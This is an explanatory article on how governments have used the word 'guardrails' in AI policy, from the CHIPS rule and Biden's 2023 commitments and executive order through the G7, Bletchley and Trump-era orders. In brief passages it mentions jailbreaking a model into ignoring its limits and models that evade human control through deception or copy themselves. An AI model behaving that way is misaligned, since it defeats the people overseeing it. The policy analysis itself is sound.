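# "Guardrails" in US and International AI Policy Statements

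## What the word means when a government uses it

In AI policy, "guardrails" are limits, short of a ban, on how people build or use artificial intelligence. The word is a metaphor from road barriers and has no fixed legal meaning. Since 2023, presidents, ministers and legislators have used it for companies' promises, orders to federal agencies and laws that carry penalties. Reporters have used it for many other things, including documents that do not contain the word.

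The word is also part of a debate about innovation. President Joe Biden's administration, Senator Chuck Schumer, the G7 and the British government presented some limits as necessary for innovation. The Trump administration has since argued that regulation endangers it, most prominently in Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025. Comparing the two positions requires knowing what a given guardrail obliged anyone to do, which is not clear from the word alone.

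### The road barrier and its appeal to politicians

The Federal Highway Administration's *Guardrail Basics* (2015) defines a guardrail as a safety barrier "intended to shield a motorist who has left the roadway". The driver still chooses the destination and the speed, and a driver who stays on the road never touches the rail. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Guardrail 101*, the best outcome for a car that leaves the road is to come to rest unhindered, so rails are for places where embankments, trees or bridge piers prevent that. The highway agency also acknowledges that a vehicle's size, speed and angle affect whether the rail works.

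Unlike real guardrails, political guardrails rarely come with a standard for judging them. Under federal policy, hardware on the National Highway System should meet published crash-test criteria, which an inspector can use to judge a particular rail.

The word "guardrails" suits a politician who wants limits without saying "regulation", because it suggests an open road with a barrier at the cliff edge rather than an agency, paperwork and delay. Axios' *AI bill roundup* (May 2023) described lawmakers as wanting to avoid getting in the way of AI's potential, but also to "put guardrails in place". Yet the bills it grouped under that word included one that was regulation by any ordinary definition. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which its sponsors were about to reintroduce, would have made companies assess the impact of certain algorithms and mitigate harm before deploying them.

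Related terms can be more politically charged than "guardrails". At a 2025 Senate hearing covered in IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called standards a "code word for regulation". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested at the same hearing that industry could work out the right standards and guardrails by itself. In this usage, a guardrail does not require government involvement. In Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), an industry lobbyist called the tone of one plan "hostile", and Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, said she would prefer public-private partnerships to be voluntary. It is usually impossible to prove whether a speaker chose "guardrails" to avoid saying "regulation", but people who disagree about whether rules should be compulsory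 can use the same word and sound as if they agree.

### Guardrails before AI

American commentators had used the image for decades. In *Guardrails*, Anderson recalls a March 1993 *Wall Street Journal* editorial by Daniel Henninger, "No Guardrails", which lamented the passing of a time when American life "seemed more settled". The conservative columnist Cal Thomas was still using the word this way in July 2026 in *When the guardrails are destroyed*, which explains the roadside barrier before applying the image to morals and manners. Henninger and Thomas both meant habits of restraint rather than legislation.

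The phrase "guardrails of democracy" is a related use. David Frum used it in the title of his *Atlantic* essay *The Seven Broken Guardrails of Democracy*, published on May 31, 2016, and the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt defined it more precisely in their 2018 book *How Democracies Die*. They argued in The New Republic that a constitution needs the support of two unwritten norms. Mutual toleration means accepting one's rivals as legitimate, and forbearance means not using every legal power to the full. For most of the twentieth century, they wrote, "these norms functioned as the guardrails of American democracy". By 2018 they thought the guardrails were weakening, according to a line quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Completely uncharted territory'*. Ziblatt also called them "soft guardrails" in a lecture at Clark University. The argument depends on these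 guardrails not being laws, because it holds that legal checks fail when politicians stop restraining themselves.

Carlos Lozada (2026) of the *New York Times* thinks the metaphor has worn out. In *Guardrails Won't Deter Trump. But You Might*, he objects that a rail does little against a reckless driver, and that the word turns citizens into spectators because it implies that someone trustworthy has already inspected the road and put up sensible barriers. Lozada is writing about presidential power, but his second objection applies just as well to technology policy, where an official who announces guardrails can leave listeners with the impression that somebody has built them.

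The word next entered diplomacy when Biden met President Xi Jinping of China by video on November 15, 2021. The White House's *Readout of President Biden's Virtual Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2021) records Biden asking for "common-sense guardrails" to stop competition from turning into conflict and keep the two governments talking. Biden used the word more loosely in his opening remarks, quoted in Axios' *Biden's meeting with Xi "substantive" but no breakthroughs* (2021). He said the two leaders were responsible for keeping competition from veering into conflict, and then said, "we need to establish some commonsense guardrails." Neither version specified what the guardrails would be, and the readout was an American summary, not a text that China had agreed to.

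By the spring of 2023, the Chinese and US governments were using "guardrails" for incompatible demands. On March 7, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, argued that American talk of guardrails meant China should not respond when slandered or attacked. If the United States kept speeding down the wrong path without braking, Qin (2023) said in *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". Later in the press conference, he called the three China–US joint communiqués the "genuine guardrails" of peace in the Taiwan Strait.

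### The CHIPS Act: a guardrail with legal force

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States if they meet certain conditions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the subsidy programme, set out those conditions in a final rule on September 25, 2023. The preamble to the rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), states that the Act "establishes guardrails" to stop recipients from supporting chip manufacturing and technology development in "foreign countries of concern". NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it the "Guardrails Rule", but its heading in the federal code, at *15 CFR Part 231*, uses a harsher term, "Clawbacks of CHIPS Funding".

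Four questions bring out what makes this guardrail binding. Whom does it bind? What must they do? Who checks? What follows a breach?

The rule applies only to organisations that have accepted an award and signed a CHIPS agreement with the department, although a separate Treasury rule sets a similar limit for firms claiming the chip investment tax credit. The limit on expansion also covers other companies in a recipient's corporate group, so a recipient cannot avoid it by giving a project in China to a sister company.

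The recipients' obligations are mostly prohibitions. For ten years from the date of the award, a recipient may not enter a significant transaction that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in a country of concern, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For an existing plant, "materially" means growth of more than 5 percent over the capacity recorded in the agreement, through a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space. The limits are looser for older "legacy" chips, which for logic chips means the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. An existing legacy plant may grow by up to 10 percent over the decade. A company may also add new legacy capacity if at least 85 percent of the output, by value, goes into products used in the market of a country of concern.

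NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*, published in September 2023, mentioned only growth at existing facilities in its definition of material expansion, which left room to argue that a new factory did not count. Commerce amended the definition that December to make clear that it did.

A second prohibition, the Technology Clawback, bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. This ban runs for the term of the award, which may be shorter or longer than ten years.

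The Secretary of Commerce checks compliance. A recipient must report any planned transaction that might count as an expansion, even one it believes to be exempt, and its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the report. The Secretary can also open a review unprompted, using information from any source. Once a review starts, the Secretary has 90 days to reach an initial decision, though requests for more information can pause this period. The recipient then has 14 days to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has 60 days to respond.

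A company that has gone through with a prohibited expansion, or refuses to abandon a planned one, owes the US government the full award, with interest. The Secretary may waive some or all of the recovery if the company signs and complies with a "mitigation agreement" that reduces the security risk. Commenters asked for the same flexibility under the Technology Clawback, but NIST refused because the Act directs that the Secretary "shall recover the full amount of an award".

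Even a guardrail of this kind can change, because much of it works through contracts, which the parties can renegotiate within what the statute allows. In August 2025 Intel announced that it had amended its CHIPS agreement. Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025) reports that the new version drops earlier project milestones and gives the company about $5.7 billion sooner than planned, but "retains some guardrails", including limits on expanding in certain countries and a ban on using the money for dividends and share buybacks. Reuters used the word more broadly than Commerce had, since the Guardrails Rule concerns foreign countries, not shareholders.

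The same four questions can sort any government statement about AI, though few will answer them all as fully as the CHIPS rule does. The voluntary commitments of July 2023, for example, named seven companies and described what they would do, but set no penalty for failing to do it. Biden's guardrails for US–China competition involved two governments and offered almost nothing on the other three questions. The test measures a statement's legal force rather than its wisdom, so a rule can answer all four questions and still leave out the new factory.

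### Biden's remarks of April 4, 2023

An early presidential use of "guardrails" in reference to AI was on April 4, 2023, when Biden met his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to the White House transcript, he said he looked forward to a discussion about "ensuring responsible innovation and appropriate guardrails" to protect Americans' rights, safety and privacy, and to address bias and disinformation.

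Biden's use of the phrase leaves the four questions largely unanswered. He named the harms the guardrails should address but did not say what the guardrails were. He came closest to stating a duty when he said that, in his view, technology companies should make sure their products are safe before releasing them. He did not say how this would be checked or what would happen if a company failed to do it. He was more specific about legislation. In the same remarks, he asked Congress for a privacy law that would strictly limit the personal data companies collect, ban targeted advertising to children and require companies to put health and safety first.

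Biden based his case for guardrails on social media, which he said had shown the harm powerful technologies can do without safeguards, especially to young people's mental health. But when a reporter asked whether AI itself was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." The phrase "appropriate guardrails" suggests that his administration had decided it wanted limits but had not yet decided which ones.

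### The engineering sense and the kinds of text

Engineers use "guardrails" more narrowly, to mean the filters and training that limit what an AI model will produce or do. The two senses overlap in *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. It warns that regulators might require guardrails to stop an AI agent from emptying bank accounts, but a criminal could then "jailbreak" the model by tricking it into ignoring them.

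What "guardrails" means in a policy statement depends largely on the kind of document it appears in. A speech commits the speaker politically but isn't legally binding. A fact sheet is a summary that a government issues for the press and public. It may describe a binding order or only a hope, so the reader has to find the document it summarizes. A communiqué is a joint statement that governments negotiate, usually at a summit. It records what they were willing to say, and courts ordinarily won't enforce it.

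An executive order has more force, but it applies to fewer people than press coverage tends to suggest. It directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. A later president can revoke it. A statute can place duties on companies directly and attach penalties, and it remains in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Agency rules, such as the CHIPS rule, get their force from a statute.

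The ranking has practical consequences. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz proposed a statute to undo President Trump's executive order on state AI laws, which it could override if it became law. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Murphy, quotes Schatz defending "common-sense regulation" by the states, but neither a press release nor an unpassed bill is binding on anyone.

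## Guardrails as a condition of innovation: US, G7 and UK statements, 2023–2024

In 2023 the American, British and G7 governments argued that AI needed guardrails in order to spread, and rarely described them as a burden on innovators. Schumer made the argument most bluntly in a speech on June 21, 2023, published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued that if people think AI is unsafe and lacks adequate guardrails, their doubts will "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". A month earlier, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) had tied AI's success to "having the right guardrails in place" so that the public could have confidence in it.

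The argument depends on trust. People avoid products they distrust, and voters who fear a product may ask their governments to stop it. Even a company that cares only about growth therefore has a reason to want limits.

Biden and Schumer also used past examples to warn against acting late. At the White House on July 21, Biden repeated his April warning about social media, this time blaming the lack of "the right safeguards". Schumer pointed to globalisation. He thought it had probably increased wealth overall but had eliminated tens of millions of jobs, and that Congress had been "far too slow" to help the people who lost them.

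Schumer also argued that companies might not install guardrails voluntarily, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so". This argument about competition supports a stronger policy than the argument from trust does. A promise can win the public's trust if people believe it, whether or not it changes what companies do. But if a careful company loses business to a careless one, only a rule that covers both will help.

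None of these speakers offered evidence that distrust was slowing the adoption of AI, and ChatGPT was spreading quickly at the time without any new law. They were predicting a future backlash, which makes their claim hard to test against events in 2023 but also explains why they wanted to act before there was proof.

### The voluntary commitments of July 21, 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House that day. The most detailed was to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Under the full text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the testers would examine whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, control physical equipment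 or copy itself. They would also look for bias and discrimination. The companies would then publish a report on each significant new model, with its limitations and the test results, but could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

The companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and copying them gives a thief the core of the product. The companies would limit access to employees who needed the weights for their jobs, and watch for insider threats as closely as they did for their most valuable trade secrets. They would also reward outsiders who found flaws, and join a forum for sharing information about risks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

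Under the labelling promise, the companies would develop watermarks or other records of origin for AI-generated audio and images, along with tools for checking whether a particular item came from their systems. The promise did not cover text, the default voices of AI assistants, or audio and images that people can easily tell from reality.

The companies also agreed to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and to develop AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. The second commitment hardly limits the companies, since they meet it by building more AI.

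Under a scope clause, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already on the market. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration's press fact sheet, omitted this limit. It described security testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release", which a reader could easily take to mean all of their systems.

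The companies faced no direct penalty for breaking a promise. Bloomberg's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that they did not need anyone's approval before releasing a model, and that they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them. The one indirect route to enforcement was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and had previously treated broken public promises as a violation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The threat of FTC action would have been more credible for a specific promise, such as publishing a report, than for a promise to "prioritize" research.

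The White House acknowledged that the commitments were not law, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended them to remain in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

The word "guardrails" does not appear in the commitments, the fact sheet or the transcript of Biden's remarks, in which he spoke of "safeguards". It came from the press and from one of the companies. The Washington Examiner's *Leading tech companies give White House commitment on AI safety guardrails* (2023) used it in the headline and the opening sentence. Another headline from the same day, *Pressured by Biden, A.I. Companies Agree to Guardrails on New Tools* (2023), appears on the press page of Paul Barrett, a researcher at New York University. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told reporters that the commitments were an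 "important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails are established for AI". The headlines implied that the companies had just agreed to guardrails, but Clegg was describing them as still to come.

The Washington Examiner also reported that outsiders would have to verify that the companies were keeping their commitments. The commitments provide for outsiders to test the models, but not for anyone to verify that the companies are complying.

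### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part applied directly to private companies.

That part concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

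Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing such models, or intending to, to give the government three kinds of information:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were securing them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Organisations also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that capacity would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

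The legal basis for this duty was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order set no penalty for failing to report, so any punishment would have had to come from existing law. The reporting provision required developers to tell the government if a model did badly in its tests, but it did not stop them from releasing the model.

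The rest of the order set deadlines for agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, had 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own AI. The guidance was to set minimum practices for federal systems that affected people's rights or safety. These included, where appropriate, checking for discrimination, telling people that an agency was using AI, and giving them human review of adverse decisions. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fell outside the order's definition of an agency, and Biden could only "encourage" them to act.

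Like the CHIPS guardrails, one of the order's instructions attached a condition to public money. It directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened for dangerous sequences.

The order also had a long section on promoting innovation, which called for at least four new AI research institutes, faster visa processing for AI specialists and a pilot programme to share computing power and data with researchers. The order put the administration's argument into practice by combining limits and support, although the support did not depend on the limits.

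The order uses "guardrails" three times, each time for something that officials had yet to design. The Energy Department was to develop "model guardrails" against nuclear, biological and similar threats. The Department of Homeland Security was to recommend possible requirements for "safety evaluations and guardrails" in a report to the president. The Education Department's toolkit for school leaders was to cover "education-specific guardrails". The word does not appear in the reporting duty, the only provision that bound AI developers directly, which uses the ordinary legal language of requirements and reports.

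### Schumer's framework and the Senate roadmap

Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted legislation. His SAFE Innovation Framework, which he presented at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had five parts, with innovation as the "north star". Security meant keeping AI away from hostile states and criminals, and protecting workers from losing their jobs to it. Accountability covered the exploitation of children and vulnerable people, racial bias in hiring, and the rights of artists and writers. Foundations meant democratic values, and elections in particular. Explainability meant users should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer.

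Schumer used "guardrails" six times in the speech, in different senses. In one passage, companies might "insert" guardrails in their products. In another, guardrails keep foreign adversaries from using American advances. Later, they are norms that the United States should encourage other nations to use. He came closest to describing a statute when he warned of a "free for all" without guardrails "regulating how AI is developed, audited, and deployed". Supporters of industry self-restraint and supporters of federal audits could both have found support in it.

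Explainability shows how hard it was to combine safety and innovation. Schumer wanted to require companies to build systems that could explain their answers. He also warned that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would stifle innovation and help America's adversaries, and he admitted that even experts often did not know why a model had produced a given answer. He left the solution to companies and experts, and said success was "not guaranteed".

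Schumer proposed AI Insight Forums to turn the framework into bills. He thought ordinary hearings, where senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each, were too slow for the subject. He held nine forums in the autumn of 2023 with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. More than 150 experts from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups took part. The topics included the workforce, elections, copyright and national security.

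The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 15, 2024. Its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a figure that came from an earlier national commission. Its proposals for limits were much more tentative. The senators encouraged committees to look for gaps in existing law and, "if necessary", to place requirements such as transparency or testing on high-risk uses, case by case. They also asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, and they supported work on bills against AI-generated child abuse material and intimate deepfakes.

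In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer presented the project as an effort to "enhance but also regulate this technology before it was too late". IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, however, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails", and The Washington Times (2024) noted that the roadmap proposed no specific legislation of its own. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, reported criticism of both the roadmap's focus on innovation and its lack of detail. Schumer had called guardrails a condition of innovation a year earlier, but the roadmap included a budget for innovation while its guardrails were mostly suggestions to committees.

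Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), another law firm's analysis, described comprehensive AI legislation as unlikely in that Congress. None passed before the session ended in January 2025. The next Congress passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the European Union also takes part, met in Hiroshima from May 19 to 21, 2023. They asked their ministers to work on generative AI and report by the end of the year. Inquirer Technology's *G7 Leaders Call For AI Regulations* (2023) quoted European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as saying "we need to agree to guardrails to develop AI in the EU". The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, a statute with fines, so by "guardrails" she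 meant something far more forceful than anything the G7 would produce.

In the G7 (2023) statement of September 7, ministers agreed that advanced AI "requires appropriate guardrails, based on risks, and international cooperation with like-minded partners". They did not define the guardrails, but they listed ten principles that a future code of conduct might contain and left each government free to choose laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture.

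The word "guardrails" does not appear in the leaders' statement of October 30, published as G7 (2023), or in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the leaders welcomed the same day. The code refers to "safeguards", "measures" and "actions". The ministers may have needed a general word in September because they had not yet settled the details, which could then be specified in the code. This explanation is more likely than an objection to "guardrails", since there is no sign of one.

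Several of the code's eleven actions closely follow the American commitments of July. Under both texts, developers should protect model weights from insiders, report a model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and test whether the model can copy itself. The overlap was probably deliberate, since the United States had stated in its July fact sheet that it wanted its commitments to support the Hiroshima process.

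The code is broader in some respects. It applies to the most advanced AI systems, including those already on the market, and covers developers' monitoring of systems after release, the quality of training data, and the protection of personal information and copyright. But it offers only "voluntary guidance", and governments may implement it however they like. The G7 promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations followed the code, but had not settled who would do the checking when the code was released.

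### Sunak and the Bletchley Declaration

On his way to Hiroshima, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told reporters that AI had benefits for the economy and public services but had to be developed "safely and securely and with guardrails in place" (Bloomberg, *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation*, 2023). The National (2023) printed the rest of the sentence, "and that has been our regulatory approach". Sunak was therefore claiming that Britain already had guardrails, or at least a policy of having them.

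On May 24, 2023, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the joint statement from that meeting, the UK Government linked guardrails to public confidence. The statement describes the British approach as a deliberately "agile response" to the technology. It mentions voluntary actions the companies were considering but sets no new requirements for them.

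In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on October 26, Sunak (2023) explained his reasoning without using the word "guardrails". He acknowledged that only the organisations building AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he chose "not to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine and test new models for the government.

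Unlike Schumer, Sunak expected public confidence to come from a government that could evaluate AI. He also argued that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain. He boasted that companies had given Britain "privileged access to their models", but he announced no law that would oblige them to keep providing it or to act on what the institute found, and he did not address this weakness in the speech.

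A week later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said developers of these models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce the dangers. The declaration does not contain the word "guardrail". It asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and commits them to further talks and research, but it imposes no legal duty on any government or company.

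The table sets these texts side by side, in order of date. Only the executive order created a legal duty for companies.

| Text | Uses "guardrail"? | Whom it bound | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statement with AI chief executives, May 24, 2023 | Yes, twice | Nobody | None |
| Schumer's speech, June 21, 2023 | Yes, six times | Nobody | None |
| Voluntary commitments, July 21, 2023 | No | Seven companies, by their own promise | No penalty; possible action by the Federal Trade Commission for deception |
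| G7 ministers' statement, September 7, 2023 | Yes, once | Nobody in law; ministers promised to draft a code | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 30, 2023 | Yes, three times, but not in the reporting duty | Federal agencies; through Commerce, developers of the largest models and holders of large computing clusters | The order set no penalty for failing to report |
| G7 leaders' statement and code of conduct, October 30, 2023 | No | Nobody; the code is voluntary | None |
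| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Nobody in law; a political commitment by 28 countries and the EU | None |

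## Regulation as a threat to innovation: the Trump administration, 2025–2026

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which he opened by condemning the previous administration's "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". The AI order was one of dozens he revoked in that document, and he gave no specific reason for ending it.

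Trump gave the reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He described certain existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the order, he did not name a product or company that the barriers had held back or use the word "guardrail".

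Reporters sometimes confuse the two orders. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) writes that Biden's order ended three days after the inauguration. But Order 14179 already refers to it as "revoked", and Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the earlier date.

The revocation ended one direct obligation on AI developers, the duty to report on the largest models. Order 14179 directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and directed the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise, though not necessarily withdraw, two memoranda on the government's own AI. Trump could not revoke the July 2023 commitments because they were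 the companies' own promises.

### Vance's case in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the argument at length on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The transcript is in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

His main claim was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing" it. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and warned that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred people from taking risks. The worry is reasonable, because companies in a young industry learn by trying things, and nobody can count the products that a rule prevented.

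Vance cited investment as evidence, crediting America's "open regulatory environment" for its spending on research. He said that more than half of the roughly $700 billion expected to go into AI in 2028 would probably be spent in the United States. That figure is a forecast, and it doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. American companies were also investing heavily while Biden's order was in force, which suggests either that the order did little harm or that it was too light to be the kind of regulation Vance feared. He didn't explain how to distinguish excessive regulation from ordinary regulation.

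Vance also argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. He said the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation left smaller companies to choose between "endless legal compliance costs" and the risk of massive fines. Some had blocked European users instead. The argument holds for any cost that does not shrink with the size of the business, such as a lawyer's opinion on what a law means. It is weaker against the American measures of 2023, because the reporting duty covered only models that took enormous computing power to train, and the "startups and the grad students" he wanted to protect were not training such models.

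Vance's third argument was that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation are very often those who "already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said that when a huge company requests a safety rule, officials should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company. Schumer's point about competition suggests that companies may also want rules because they fear careless rivals. A company can have both motives, and a rule it requests out of self-interest can still be a good one.

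Incumbents also disagree about regulation. By August 2026, according to Gao, Anthropic was calling for mandatory testing and supported giving the government power to block dangerous models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all far older and richer companies, opposed early restrictions on models and warned that without open models, a few large companies with closed ones would monopolise the market. Vance's question is useful to ask any of them, but it does not show that the demand for rules comes mainly from companies trying to keep others out.

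Vance's last argument was that countries that let fear guide them would fall behind in AI. He said AI's future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He illustrated the point with a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, saying that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". This argument can hold even if AI is unsafe, as long as falling behind is worse. It also leaves open who decides which hands are the right ones, which governments usually settle through licences and export controls.

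Vance accepted some limits. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", to block authoritarian governments from using AI against other countries, and to keep American systems "free from ideological bias". He supported protecting children from online predators, but distinguished this from stopping adults from reading what a government considers misinformation. Near the end he conceded that his position did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", and added, "but focus matters". He did not say which concerns would remain. The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025) shortened the concession to say that safety itself would not go out the window, a slightly broader commitment than he made.

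The word "guardrails" does not appear in the transcript. Vance spoke of "excessive regulation", "onerous international rules" and an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He used "safeguard" twice, both times as a verb, for protecting American technology and America's advantage. The contrast between guardrails and innovation came from reporters. The Hill described Biden's order as having "placed guardrails on AI innovation", which implies that the guardrails restrict innovation. Schumer had used the word for measures meant to keep innovation going. A reader of the article could easily conclude that Vance had opposed guardrails, but he had criticized regulation in terms that nobody uses for rules they support.

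More than 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's joint statement and its pledge to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain did not sign. The statement was not legally binding, so the refusal changed no company's obligations, but at the 2023 summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley, the United States had joined a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm.

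### The Action Plan and the state laws

In July 2025 the US federal government published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Order 14179 had called for. It applies mainly to the government itself, and its three pillars are faster innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. On its web page about the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration puts speed first because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". Sunak, by contrast, had hoped that leadership in safety would bring investment to Britain.

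The plan still called for safety testing, with the government evaluating frontier models for national security risks. This made Vance's concession somewhat more specific. The plan also recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass prudent ones.

Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with the order on state AI laws that Senators Murphy and Schatz later tried to undo. Only a federal law, or a rule based on one, can preempt state law, so the executive order worked indirectly. It directed the Commerce Department to list overly burdensome state laws, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and, as Gao reports, raised the possibility of using federal funds to press states into dropping theirs. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified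 California as the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

The administration's list of AI orders includes one titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". Its link contains the words "eliminating state law obstruction", probably from an earlier title. The difference in wording matters because preemption can either replace fifty sets of state rules with a single federal one or remove them and put little in their place. The White House (2026) followed the order with a proposed National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026.

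This was Vance's argument about compliance costs, applied to American state laws instead of EU rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, similarly warned that a patchwork of state laws used up resources that companies could put into safety research. But he wanted a national standard, and hoped that similar laws in California, New York and Illinois would become the model for it. Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the state laws.

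### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It first credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The concern is hacking, and most of the order deals with defending computer systems. Its measures include a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

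The part on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The process would set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models cross it. The framework would let developers ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

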